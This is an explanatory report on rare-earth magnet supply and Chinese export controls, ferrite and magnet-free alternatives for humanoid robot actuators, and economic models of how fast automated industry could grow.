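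Prices show the shortage of magnet metals more directly. The price of dysprosium oxide delivered to North America averaged about 4.4 times the Chinese price in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's tougher rare earths rules put pressure on supply* (2026), and was 10 times the Chinese price in April 2026. On 17 November 2026 it sold for about $4,875 a kilogram in Europe, nearly 22 times the Chinese price and twice the peak of 2011. Terbium oxide cost $10,500 in Europe and $944 in China. Few deals take place outside China, so a large buyer with a long contract may pay a different price.

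Even at $4,875, the dysprosium in a typical humanoid would cost about $320, compared with $15 in China. A Western robot maker could easily pay the premium if it could find a seller. Sanderson likewise finds that large British companies worry much more about late deliveries than prices.

### Which rules apply at the end of 2026

On 9 October 2025, China announced much wider export controls. They added five more rare earths, along with equipment and technology for every step from mining to magnet-making. Foreign companies would also need a Chinese licence to export certain products between two other countries if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent of the products' value. For example, a magnet factory in Vietnam could have needed Beijing's approval to supply a robot maker in Germany.

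China suspended these rules a month later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and the suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Rare Earth Trade Report (October 2026)* (2026) dates an extension to September, when the two presidents met again. China's commerce ministry announced it on 9 November, as reported in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). By the end of November 2026 the position was as follows:

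- The licences of April 2025 still apply to exports to every country and have no end date.
- The wider rules of October 2025 remain suspended until 10 January 2027.
- China bans exports of "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, to military users in the United States and Japan.
- China also bans such exports to a growing list of named companies.

The list of companies matters most for future supply because it includes firms trying to replace Chinese producers. In June 2026 China added ten American companies, among them MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Traders who pass on Chinese material to these companies are also liable, so some may refuse to deal with them at all. S&P Global reports that in July China restricted sales to several European firms, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall.

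Japan has faced the broadest restrictions. In January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan would help defend Taiwan, China banned dual-use exports to Japan for any purpose that could strengthen its military. In February it banned such exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list, including the magnet maker TDK. Japan had been one of the few countries still receiving controlled compounds and metals, but these shipments dropped sharply, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator. Exports to South Korea, meanwhile, reached a record in April.

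Europe has had an easier time getting licences. *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a ministry spokesman as saying in October that China would keep approving licences for Europe and hoped for help with Chinese companies' licence applications in return. Licensing lets China favour particular countries or companies more precisely than its 2010 export quotas did.

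### New supply outside China

Governments have spent far more on alternatives than they did after 2010. *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts over $7.3 billion in US government commitments. *Washington's five-week rare earths funding surge* (McGuire, 2026) describes seven deals in mid-2026 that together backed projects worth over $4 billion. Some of the commitments are only letters of intent, and much of the capacity does not exist yet.

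| Project | Already running | Planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, United States | NdPr oxide, and NdPr metal since 2025 | Dysprosium and terbium separation, due to start up from mid-2026; a second magnet factory |
| Lynas, Australia and Malaysia | NdPr, and small amounts of dysprosium and terbium since 2025 | Capacity for 5,000 tonnes a year of heavy rare earth feedstock |
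| Serra Verde, Brazil | Mining of all four magnet rare earths since 2024 | 6,400 tonnes of rare earth oxides a year by the end of 2027 |
| Less Common Metals, Britain | About 2,500 tonnes a year of rare earth metals and alloys | A plant in France |
| Solvay, France | Rare earth separation | Expansion to cover 30 percent of Europe's magnet needs by 2030 |
| US magnet factories | A few plants, including one in South Carolina that opened in 2025 | Up to 50,000 tonnes of magnets a year by 2030 |

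MP Materials has received the most unusual support. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to buy $400 million of its shares and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for NdPr for ten years, with the government paying the difference if the market price falls below that. The department also promised to take the entire output of the company's second magnet factory for ten years. The price guarantee has been fairly cheap so far, since MP Materials recorded $8.1 million of income from it in the third quarter of 2026.

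The guarantee is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened to Molycorp. Several analysts told S&P Global in May 2026 that if China relaxed its controls, prices outside China would fall and many new projects would lose money. Lynas has a similar minimum price in its contract with Japan, and by late October minimum prices covered more than half of its output. Chinese magnet makers would still have an advantage, because they can reclaim a 13 percent tax on their raw materials when they export.

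Some figures in the table overstate the available supply. Lynas's 5,000 tonnes of feedstock is a mixture of heavy rare earths, only part of which is dysprosium and terbium, and the company has agreed to sell up to 75 percent of its heavy rare earth oxides to Japan. Serra Verde has secured a $565 million US government loan, and USA Rare Earth has agreed to buy it for $2.8 billion, but Serra Verde's ore still needs a separation plant. S&P Global reports that no notable new heavy rare earth capacity is due to open before 2027.

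The planned American magnet factories could supply about 15 million humanoids a year if they all opened and served no other customers. The factories would need roughly 14,000 tonnes of NdPr, nearly twice what Lynas and MP Materials now refine together, and almost 900 tonnes of dysprosium. Many of them will probably open late, run below capacity or never be built.

For now, new mines outside China will keep supplying Asian customers. Jamasmie (2026), in *Billions in US-funded rare earths flowing to Asian markets*, reports that most of the output Washington has paid for still goes to Asia. A South African mine is expected to make its first sales to buyers in China in early 2027.

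The European Union aims to ensure that by 2030 no single outside country supplies more than 65 percent of its consumption of any strategic raw material, including the magnet rare earths. The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* points out that Europe has almost no refining capacity to meet this target. G7 leaders set their own import targets in June 2026. Such targets give companies a reason to look for other suppliers, but meeting them still requires building refineries.

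### Who gets to build robots

A total Chinese embargo today would not prevent Western firms from building humanoids in small numbers. Making 100,000 humanoids would take 325 tonnes of magnets, less than 2 percent of what factories outside China produce in a year. A company planning to build 10,000 robots a year could stockpile a year's supply of magnets, about 33 tonnes. The rare earths in them would cost less than $5 million, even at November's European prices. Judging by Musk's experience, a firm without such a stockpile could lose months while it arranged new supplies.

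Once production reached a few million robots a year, an embargo would seriously constrain robot makers outside China. They would have to compete for magnets with car makers and armies, and governments would probably supply the armies first. By 2030 the Pentagon alone could need nearly half of the magnets now made outside China, according to *Pentagon rare earth push collides with China's grip* (McClelland, 2026). Chinese firms would face no such shortage, and could even have more metal because less would be exported. An embargo would therefore affect where robots were built much more than how many the world could build, at least until Chinese factories reached their own limits.

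This is partly guesswork, because robots used almost no magnets in either episode. All the humanoids made in 2025 contained around 50 tonnes of magnets, or 0.015 percent of world output. A robot industry that needed a tenth of the world's magnets could not rely on what other industries leave over, as one this small can. In 2025, blocking magnets also meant stopping foreign car plants that were valuable customers, and Beijing soon began approving licences. If robots became important to military and economic power, China might accept larger losses to keep magnets from a rival.

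Neither episode was a complete, years-long embargo. CSIS thinks China would be highly likely to cut off the United States and its allies if a conflict over Taiwan escalated, and that cut-off could easily last longer than the one in 2025. The US government is building a $12 billion stockpile of critical materials, but Tom's Hardware puts this at only 60 days' supply. That would have covered most of the spring 2025 shortage but would be of little use in a long war.

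China has also begun to connect its rare earth industry to its robot makers. On 16 June 2026, officials from the China Rare Earth Industry Association met a state-backed humanoid research centre in Beijing, along with local government and metals researchers. Adamas Intelligence's *First US humanoid pure-play IPO readies, Germany’s NEURA raises $1.4B* reports that they discussed which magnet grades robot joints need and agreed to set up a permanent, government-backed body to coordinate everyone from miners to humanoid makers. Adamas compares this to how China built up its solar industry, but is waiting to see whether the agreement produces magnet standards for robots or supply contracts. If the new body gives Chinese robot makers priority access to dysprosium, foreign firms could run short even if China announces no new export controls.

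## Engineering research: actuators with fewer or no rare earths

A robot maker that cannot buy dysprosium or neodymium can still build robots, but they would be heavier and run hotter. Engineers made motors with weaker magnets, or with none, for a century before anyone discovered neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets. Most joints in a humanoid could probably use ferrite, a cheap magnet made mainly of iron oxide, if the maker accepted a robot 15 to 50 percent heavier. Rare-earth magnets are much harder to replace in finger motors.

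### How a weaker magnet affects a motor

A motor turns because magnetic forces pull sideways on the surface of its rotor. The pull on each square metre is roughly the strength of the magnetic field in the air gap between rotor and stator (the magnetic loading, B) times the current flowing past each metre of the gap's circumference (the electric loading, A). Multiplying this by the rotor's surface area and its radius gives the torque:

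T ≈ 2 × V × B × A

V is the volume of the rotor. A rotor 80 millimetres across and 20 millimetres long, with a magnetic field of 0.8 tesla and a current loading of 20,000 amps per metre, gives about 3.2 newton metres. A 36-to-1 gearbox raises that to about 115 newton metres, enough for a humanoid's knee in fast walking.

If a weaker magnet halves the field, the torque halves too. Doubling the current restores the torque but quadruples the heat in the coils, because that heat grows with the square of the current. The designer can instead double the rotor's volume or the gear ratio.

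Heat usually limits how much current a motor can carry for long, so engineers can compare motors by the torque they sustain per kilogram for a given rise in temperature. This figure grows in proportion to the radius of the air gap, according to *Alternative Metrics to Select Motors for Quasi-Direct Drive Actuators* (2022). A rotor 40 percent wider can be half as long and still produce the same torque, which is why joint motors tend to be wide, flat rings.

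Engineers compare magnets by their energy product, quoted in kilojoules per cubic metre. *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014) defines it as twice the work a magnet can do. The table gives typical values, along with the remanence, the field a magnet keeps after being magnetised.

| Magnet | Energy product (kJ/m³) | Remanence (tesla) |
|---|---|---|
| NdFeB | 250–400 | 1.1–1.4 |
| Samarium-cobalt | 150–250 | 0.9–1.1 |
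| Ferrite | 30–40 | 0.35–0.45 |

Samarium-cobalt magnets work at over 300 °C and need no dysprosium. But samarium is a rare earth, and China has required export licences for it since April 2025, so switching to these magnets does little to help a firm that China has cut off.

### Why ferrite motors are not ten times heavier

Ferrite has about a tenth of NdFeB's energy product, yet Alden estimates that a ferrite motor needs to be only about 30 percent heavier than an NdFeB motor to produce the same torque. The Japanese car-parts maker Astemo gives the same figure for its own car motors in *Driving a sustainable future with rare-earth-free motors*.

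Part of the explanation is that energy product exaggerates the difference between ferrite and NdFeB magnets. Energy product grows with the square of the remanence, while torque grows only in proportion to the field. Ferrite's remanence is about a third of NdFeB's, so its energy product is only about a ninth.

Rotor design recovers much of the rest. Engineers can bury ferrite magnets in the rotor's steel so that a large area of magnet feeds its field into a smaller area of air gap. They can also cut curved slots into the steel so that a magnetic field passes through the rotor more easily in some directions than in others. The rotor then turns to line up its easy direction with the field from the coils, as an iron nail swings into line with a magnet. This effect, called reluctance torque, works even without magnets in the rotor.

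*Performance Assessment of Ferrite-Assisted Synchronous Reluctance Motors for Traction Applications* (Ferrari, Dilevrano and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of four car motors designed this way. The last column is calculated from the paper's torque figures.

| Motor | Peak torque per kilogram (Nm) | Peak torque per litre (Nm) | Extra weight for the same torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| NdFeB | 13.4 | 87.1 | – |
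| Ferrite, lower top speed | 11.9 | 81.6 | 13% |
| Ferrite, higher top speed | 10.0 | 62.9 | 34% |
| No magnets | 11.1 | 64.2 | 21% |

Magnets made up only 5 to 9 percent of the weight of the three motors that had them. The ferrite motors used about twice as much magnet by weight per newton metre of torque as the NdFeB motor. At that ratio, a humanoid would need around 7 kilograms of ferrite instead of 3.25 kilograms of NdFeB.

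These figures somewhat overstate ferrite's performance. They describe ten-second bursts with water cooling, and the ferrite motors had more tightly packed copper than the NdFeB one. At peak torque, any more current would have permanently demagnetised both ferrite motors. Ferrite resists demagnetisation least when cold, the reverse of NdFeB, and at 0 °C the ferrite motors could carry about 23 percent less current. A robot working outdoors in winter would need a bigger margin against demagnetisation.

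Dilevrano, Ragazzo and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic estimate in *Comparative Design of Ferrite- and NdFeB-PMSMs using the (x,b) Design Plane*. They designed a ferrite motor and an NdFeB motor of the same diameter to the specifications of a Tesla Model 3. The ferrite motor needed 37.5 percent more current, and a short circuit would have demagnetised all of its magnets. They describe the ferrite motor as 47 percent longer, but the lengths they list, 211 and 114 millimetres, make it 85 percent longer. It would also have been heavier by roughly the same proportion.

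Thirty percent is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for car motors, within a range of about 13 to 85 percent. Several teams have also built ferrite motors. *Design, Analysis and Experimental Evaluation of a Novel High-Speed High-Power Ferrite IPM*, by Hoang, Yu and colleagues, describes tests of an 80-kilowatt motor. The Japanese magnet maker Proterial got over 100 kilowatts from a prototype, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Proterial Builds Ferrite-Magnet Motor Prototype, Adds AI to Its Toolkit*.

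Robot joints are a less favourable case. The rotor of a typical joint motor is a thin ring with many small magnets on its surface, which leaves little room for buried magnets or curved slots. Replacing the NdFeB in such a ring with ferrite, without changing the design, would reduce the torque by about two thirds, so a ferrite joint motor needs a thicker rotor designed from scratch.

Today's joints, however, leave a lot of room for improvement. Huang and colleagues report that a leg actuator they designed by computer search sustains 35.7 newton metres of torque per kilogram, about 60 percent more than a widely used commercial one. If ferrite made the whole actuator 30 percent heavier, it would still sustain over 20 percent more torque per kilogram than the commercial one. If ferrite made it 85 percent heavier, it would sustain less. The comparison rests on one prototype, but it suggests that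 better design could offset much of the weight added by switching to ferrite.

### Keeping neodymium but using less dysprosium

Dysprosium is scarcer than neodymium outside China, and magnet makers have made more progress in removing it. Besides using grain boundary diffusion, they can make the magnet's grains smaller, and so harder to demagnetise. In 2016 Honda and Daido Steel put NdFeB magnets with very fine grains and no heavy rare earths into the motor of a hybrid car. Proterial has since developed heavy-rare-earth-free magnets for electric cars, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Proterial Develops Heavy-Rare-Earth-Free Neo Sintered Magnet for EV Motors*. Car motors run hotter than most robot joints are likely to, so magnets that survive in them should suit robots too.

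Other work is at an earlier stage. Ames National Laboratory's *System-level demonstration of a torque coupler with CMI magnets* describes dysprosium-free magnets in a 70-watt coupling, a device that passes torque across a gap. In 2018 Toyota announced a magnet that, in some uses, replaced up to half of the neodymium with lanthanum and cerium. Both metals are by-products that miners struggle to sell, so using them would also ease the balance problem.

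Cooling the joint also saves dysprosium, because magnets that run cooler can be of a lower heat grade. *Design and Characterization of 3D Printed, Open-Source Actuators for Legged Locomotion* (2022) describes a leg actuator cooled by two small $5 fans. Several of the robots in a 2026 humanoid marathon had actively cooled joints, according to AMDT Lab's *AI + Electric Motors for Robotics*. A firm that could buy neodymium but no heavy rare earths could probably keep its existing designs by using finer-grained magnets and better cooling.

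### Motors without magnets

A motor without permanent magnets has to make its whole magnetic field with current. There are several kinds:

- In an induction motor, the moving field of the stator drives currents through metal bars in the rotor, and these currents create the rotor's field.
- A wound-rotor motor has coils on the rotor, and sliding contacts usually feed them.
- A reluctance motor has only shaped steel in its rotor and relies entirely on reluctance torque.

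The first two generate heat inside the rotor, where it is hard to remove. A reluctance motor avoids that. In simulations by Ferrari and colleagues, it produced more peak torque per kilogram than one of the ferrite motors.

Peak torque is a poor test of a robot's motors, though, because the joints spend much of their time holding a moderate load without moving. Holding a load takes current, which heats the motor. In a permanent-magnet motor, torque is proportional to current, so a quarter of peak torque takes a quarter of the peak current and produces a sixteenth of the peak heat. In an ideal reluctance motor, the current also has to create the magnetic field, so torque grows with the square of the current. A quarter of peak torque therefore takes half the peak current and produces a quarter of the peak heat. If both motors produce the same heat at peak torque, the reluctance motor produces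 four times as much as the other at a quarter of peak torque. In real motors, the steel saturates at high current, which reduces the difference somewhat.

Doing without magnets is even harder in small motors. A magnet gives the same field at any size, but a coil half as big in every direction needs twice the current density to produce the same field, so each gram of copper gives off four times the heat. *A New Switched Reluctance Motor with Embedded Permanent Magnets for Transportation Electrification* (2024) compares small reluctance-type motors that deliver between about 4 and 10.5 newton metres per litre. The best is the paper's own design, which has embedded magnets. The magnet-free motor that Ferrari and colleagues simulated, which is sized for a car, reached 64 newton metres per litre, but with water cooling and only for ten seconds.

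Brakes and screws that lock when the power is off would remove much of the holding problem, as would springs or counterweights that carry part of the load. All of these add parts and weight, and a locked joint cannot give way when someone bumps into it.

Magnet-free motors could help robot makers most if carmakers used them, since cars, unlike robots, do not have to hold a pose. If half of the electric cars with magnet motors used magnet-free ones instead, that would free up enough heavy rare earth for 13 million robots a year, with no change to the robots.

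### Gears, fluids and aluminium wire

Higher gearing saves magnets because a smaller motor can do the same work. But *Draft: A Parametric Tool for Robot Design Exploration* (2026) fits curves to a catalogue of actuators and finds that, at a given output torque, the gear ratio hardly affects the total mass, because the gearbox gets heavier as the motor gets lighter. Mass grows with torque to the power 0.67, so an actuator with twice the torque weighs about 59 percent more.

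High gearing also keeps a joint cool while it holds a load. *SCALER* (2023) describes a climbing robot that has to grip and hang for long periods. The robot uses medium-to-high gear ratios because motors with little gearing would overheat, and some of its joints have two motors to spread the heat. However, gearing shifts demand onto precision reducers, which are currently scarcer than magnets relative to what a large robot industry would need.

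Hydraulic joints need no magnets of their own. A pump pushes oil through valves into cylinders, and closing a valve holds the load without using power. One motor in the torso can drive the pump, and the extra weight of a ferrite or induction motor matters less there than in a limb. Boston Dynamics' Atlas ran and did backflips on hydraulics until the company replaced it with an electric version in April 2024. According to humanoid.guide, that decision ended whole-body hydraulics in humanoids. Hydraulic robots leak, make noise and waste energy in their valves, which also require precise machining. Hydraulics remain an option if magnets become very scarce, and most excavators already use them. Compressed air is cleaner than oil but springy, so it suits grippers better than legs.

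Aluminium windings reduce the need for copper but not for rare earths. By volume, aluminium conducts about 61 percent as well as copper and weighs 30 percent as much, so an aluminium wire with the same resistance has about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area and half the weight. The stator has to grow to fit the thicker wire, which would make a motor with an already weak magnetic field even larger.

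### An illustration: a hip and a finger without NdFeB

This example uses invented but plausible numbers to show how these choices combine. The hip actuator is based on the largest one in *X2-N*, which reaches 120 newton metres. Suppose that magnets, steel and copper make up 500 of its 990 grams, and that holding a bent leg produces 40 watts of heat. Suppose also that a redesigned ferrite rotor gives 77 percent of the torque for the same current and size, which matches a 30 percent weight penalty.

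The finger actuator weighs 50 grams, including a 30-gram motor. It has 100-to-1 gearing and gives off 1 watt of heat while gripping. A motor this small has no space for thick or angled magnets, so we assume ferrite gives only a third of the torque that rare-earth magnets would.

| Design | Gear ratio | Mass | Heat while holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip, NdFeB | 16 to 1 | 990 g | 40 W |
| Hip, ferrite, same size | 16 to 1 | 990 g | 68 W |
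| Hip, ferrite, longer motor | 16 to 1 | 1,140 g | 52 W |
| Hip, ferrite, more gearing | 21 to 1 | about 1,000 g | 40 W |
| Finger, NdFeB | 100 to 1 | 50 g | 1 W |
| Finger, ferrite, same size | 100 to 1 | 50 g | 9 W |
| Finger, ferrite, longer motor | 100 to 1 | 110 g | 3 W |
| Finger, ferrite, more gearing | 300 to 1 | just over 50 g | 1 W |

Either a longer motor or extra gearing would work at the hip. The longer motor gives off more heat in total but has more material to absorb it, so it gets about as hot as the original. Extra gearing adds almost no weight, but it raises the inertia felt at the joint by about 70 percent, which makes the leg worse at absorbing impacts. The table assumes that ferrite torque is proportional to current. A design that relied heavily on reluctance torque would run hotter while holding than the table shows.

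The finger does badly in every row. Nine watts would quickly overheat a motor the size of a fingertip. Lengthening a hand's 25 motors would add 1.5 kilograms at the end of the arm. With 300-to-1 gearing, the motor would have to spin three times as fast to move the finger at the same speed, and the tiny gears would wear faster. Small motors are hard to keep cool even with NdFeB. *High Torque Density PCB Axial Flux Permanent Magnet Motor for Micro Robots* (2025) describes a motor 19 millimetres across whose designers stacked 48 layers of printed circuit to fit in enough copper.

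Some designers already put the finger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with polymer cords, like tendons. That leaves more room for ferrite magnets, though the cords stretch and wear. It would be easier to keep NdFeB magnets in the hands and use ferrite everywhere else. If each of 50 finger motors contained 3 grams of NdFeB, a robot would need 150 grams of it instead of 3.25 kilograms. With the same percentage of dysprosium in the magnets, today's heavy rare earth supply would be enough for about 1.8 billion robots a year instead of 83 million.

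The weight penalty grows when every joint is heavier, because the joints also have to carry one another. The research firm IDTechEx finds that actuators make up about 56 percent of a humanoid's weight, according to Power Systems Design. If each actuator were 15 percent heavier, like the hip with the longer motor, the robot would weigh 8 percent more even before its joints were strengthened to carry the extra weight. If the required torque rises with the robot's weight, the 0.67 power law gives a total increase of about 15 percent. With motors 85 percent heavier, the total increase would be almost 50 percent. An 80-kilogram robot would weigh 92 kilograms in the first case and nearly 120 in the second. A robot that heavy would be slower, use more power and be more dangerous if it fell on someone.

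Ferrite itself would be easy to supply. Ten million robots would need around 70,000 tonnes, and a billion would need 7 million tonnes, at least seven times the world's current output of all permanent magnets. But the ingredients are iron oxide and fairly common strontium or barium compounds, which don't require rare-earth separation.

### New magnet materials

Ferrite magnets perform far worse than NdFeB magnets, and no cheap magnet offers performance in between. *Permanent Magnets Based on Hard Ferrite Ceramics* (2023) argues that even a modest improvement in the cheaper magnets would let them replace rare-earth magnets in some products.

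Iron nitride is the candidate closest to large-scale production. The American company Niron Magnetics makes it from iron and nitrogen with a method from the University of Minnesota. MPR News' *Minnesota magnet maker receives federal loan to streamline construction of Sartell facility* (2026) reports the company's claim that its magnets are more powerful than rare earth ones. That may be true of iron nitride's exceptionally high magnetisation, but a motor magnet must also resist demagnetisation, which iron nitride does poorly. It also breaks down at a few hundred degrees, so makers cannot sinter it like NdFeB. Niron and the motor maker Bimotal showed prototype motors for vehicles and robot actuators in January 2026, according to S&P Global's *CES 2026*. Independent tests of a complete robot joint would be better evidence than either company's claims.

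Iron nitride production is still tiny. Niron's Minneapolis plant can make just over 5 tons a year, enough for about 1,500 humanoids if iron nitride could replace NdFeB kilogram for kilogram. The company is also building a 1,500-ton plant in Sartell, Minnesota. The steel frame went up in September 2026 (Niron Magnetics 2026). Niron expects to open the first part in 2027 and the rest by 2028, but in October 2024 it expected the plant to come online in 2026.

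In November 2026 Niron chose Dothan, Alabama, for a $1.8 billion plant that would make 10,000 tons of magnets a year, according to Newsroom America. *Niron Sets Path to Establish Manufacturing of Rare Earth-Free Magnets*, in Magnetics Magazine, reported an earlier plan to open such a plant in 2029. On the same generous assumption, the plant could supply about 3 million humanoids a year. That would help American robot makers a good deal under an embargo, although cars, electronics and weapons would compete for the same magnets.

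### What AI search has found so far

AI has made it much faster to propose new magnetic materials. In June 2026 the US government's Ames National Laboratory presented a tool that combines physics with AI to search for rare-earth-free magnets, according to AZoM's *Securing America’s Critical Mineral Supply Through Physics-Informed AI* (2026). The Munich start-up alqem is searching for magnets made from abundant elements, as its co-founder explains in *AI instead of rare earths*. In 2025 researchers at the University of New Hampshire used AI to build a database of over 67,000 magnetic compounds and identified 25 that were not previously known to stay magnetic at high temperatures.

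Some new magnetic materials are no use in motors. Vals AI's *Two Room-Temperature Antiferromagnetic Semiconductor Candidates* (2026) presents two materials that a team of AI agents found for computer memory. One is a new compound, and chemists first made the other in 1999. In both, neighbouring atoms should cancel each other's magnetism, which suits memory chips but means the materials would not supply the magnetic field a motor needs.

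Few AI-designed magnets have been made. The British company Materials Nexus announced in 2024 that it had designed a rare-earth-free magnet with AI and made it in a laboratory within three months. No AI-designed magnet is yet sold in the quantities a robot factory would need. Iron nitride, another rare-earth-free magnet material, came from ordinary laboratory research.

Predicting a compound's properties is also easier than making a good magnet from it. A computer can calculate a crystal's magnetisation and how strongly the crystal holds it along one axis, but the coercivity of a real magnet depends on its grains, their boundaries and their flaws, and is commonly only a fifth to a third of the theoretical limit. Improving it takes many rounds of milling, heating and measuring. Automated laboratories could run those rounds faster, and AI may be at least as useful in that work as in choosing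 the compound.

The time from discovery to production has varied widely for earlier magnets. Researchers at General Motors and Sumitomo Special Metals independently discovered NdFeB in the early 1980s, and companies were selling it within about four years. Its first bulk use was in hard disk drives. Sumitomo could press and sinter it much as it already did samarium-cobalt. Ferrite magnets also went on sale within a few years of the first papers on them, which Philips researchers published in 1952. By contrast, a Japanese physicist reported iron nitride's unusual magnetism in 1972, and the first full-sized factory is scheduled to open in 2027, 55 years later. A new magnet that existing factories could make might reach robots in three to five years, perhaps less with AI running the experiments. One that needed a new manufacturing process would take longer, unless AI also greatly sped up developing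 the process and building the plant.

### Prototypes and production

Ferrite joints require no new discovery, so a firm facing an embargo would probably turn to them first. The research mostly covers car motors and single prototypes, so it is hard to judge how quickly the firm could switch. A ten-second test cannot show whether a joint would survive thousands of hours of walking, falls and cold weather. Prototype costs are also a poor guide to factory costs. ASME's *Magnets Make the Motor* lists ferrite magnets at $3 a pound and those with neodymium and dysprosium at $90, but the ferrite robot also needs more steel, copper and battery capacity.

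Astemo plans to start selling its ferrite motors in 2030, which reflects how long carmakers usually take to trust a new motor. A robot maker with no other source of magnets could accept more breakdowns and adopt ferrite sooner. A switch within one or two years seems possible for a firm that already designs its own actuators, though making millions of them would take somewhat longer. Ferrite actuators would then be acceptable for most jobs and poor for a few, as synthetic rubber was in the 1940s.

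### Machines that need not match a human hand

Much physical work does not require a machine that walks or has fingers. A wheeled robot uses no torque to stand still, and a few extra kilograms near the ground make it more stable. Forklifts and excavators need to be heavy anyway so they don't tip over. An industrial arm stands on a floor that can bear the extra weight. The weight of its outer joints still loads the inner ones, but a counterweight can balance much of that load. The German company Ziehl-Abegg has already built a lift motor with ferrite magnets, according to Machine Design's *Integrated Actuation is Key to Affordable Humanoids*.

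A country or an AI system short of rare earths could therefore automate warehouses, mines and many factories with ferrite, induction or hydraulic machines, and save its NdFeB magnets for robot hands and anything that flies. Extra weight matters most for drones, but their motors are small. At 40 grams of magnet per drone, the 21,000 tonnes that factories outside China make each year would be enough for about 500 million drones.

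## Growth models: how fast automated industry could copy itself

The estimates of robot production so far assume that people plan, build and run the factories. If robots could do that work, each generation of robots would help build the next, and a lack of workers would no longer hold back growth. Models of such an economy suggest that industry could double in size about once a year, after several years of slower growth. Metals hardly slow growth in these models, but the models are too coarse to reveal a shortage of a single metal or part.

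### From directed workers to self-copying factories

In their May 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar call this feedback an industrial explosion. They expect AI systems to direct human workers first, then robots to replace those workers, and eventually very small machines to do the building.

In the first stage, workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. AI would use the recordings to advise each worker in real time, improve how whole factories run, and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. This stage requires no robots, so it could start soon after AI can do most office work. Forethought expects it to increase output tenfold in only a few years.

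The estimated gain depends partly on the claim that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average one. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses much smaller gaps in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on how fast a fully automated economy could grow. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant in the top tenth produces roughly 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the variation between plants comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. Closing that part of the gap would raise output by around 12 percent.

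Better management also can't get unlimited output from existing machines. Chinese magnet factories, for example, have only enough spare capacity to raise output by about 50%. A tenfold increase would require new plants, however well AI managed the staff.

In the second stage, factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the whole network would reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. Production would also become cheaper with experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

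Suppose each doubling takes a year at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. These times add up to no more than six years, so in the model the number of robots becomes infinite by year six. In reality, something would slow growth before then. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that sunlight sets the final limit, at about 100 trillion robots if each used as much power as a human body and together they used 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the earth.

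Davidson and Hadshar's third stage is the most speculative. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They take these rates as evidence that tiny machines might eventually reproduce as quickly, but nobody knows how to build machines that could.

### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots would double at the start of the second stage. Both methods assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it.

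The first is based on how long factories take to produce their own worth. American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value that year, after paying for materials and services. (The note has billions instead of trillions, which doesn't affect the ratio.)

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

A table in the note inverts this formula, dividing value added by capital. That would give 0.48, the share of their capital that manufacturers can reproduce in a year.

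Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure. They think robots' ability to work day and night would more than make up for the cost of using them. Better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. They conclude that the number of robots could double in about a year or less.

This calculation leaves out compounding. New factories would start producing before the two years were up, which would cut the unadjusted doubling time to about 1.4 years. More seriously, it includes only the manufacturers' own plant, when the mines, power stations and railways that supply them would have to double too.

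The second estimate is based on how long a humanoid takes to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night could do three times as much, and one as good as the best workers could do twice as much again, so it would earn $240,000. At a price of $100,000, the sum is:

100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

The table also inverts this ratio. Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short, because a robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If a factory normally pays for itself over ten years and now has to do so in one, that share becomes ten times larger. Building factories in weeks would cost even more. These problems raise the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI office work brings it back to about one.

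They are right to give this method less weight, because the $240,000 is based on what people earn now, and pay for manual work would probably fall once hundreds of millions of robots were competing for it. The appendix is also inconsistent. It gives a doubling time of about a year for both methods but ends by saying that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

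### Input-output tables

Binder avoids the main weakness of the first estimate by including every supplier. It uses an input-output table, which lists what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950. He was right to within a couple of percentage points.

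The US government still surveys businesses every five years to compile the tables (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). The latest set covers 402 industries in 2017, and the growth model uses 398 of them. For each industry, the tables list the inputs that go into a dollar's worth of output, such as the electricity, ore and machining used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

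Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would be pointless, since nobody would be available to work in them. If factories could also make their own workers, an economy could put nearly all its output into expanding. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow, called the maximum growth rate.

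An invented economy with only two products, steel and machines, shows how this works. Each machine in a workshop builds one new machine a year from 10 tonnes of steel, and each machine in a steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. Machines never wear out, and labour is free.

Each new machine takes one machine-year of work in the workshop. Its steel takes another half a machine-year, because ten tonnes is half of what a steelworks machine makes in a year. The total is 1.5 machine-years. An economy with 1,000 machines in workshops and 500 in steelworks can therefore build machines at a rate of 1,000 a year, and its growth rate is:

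g = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67 per year

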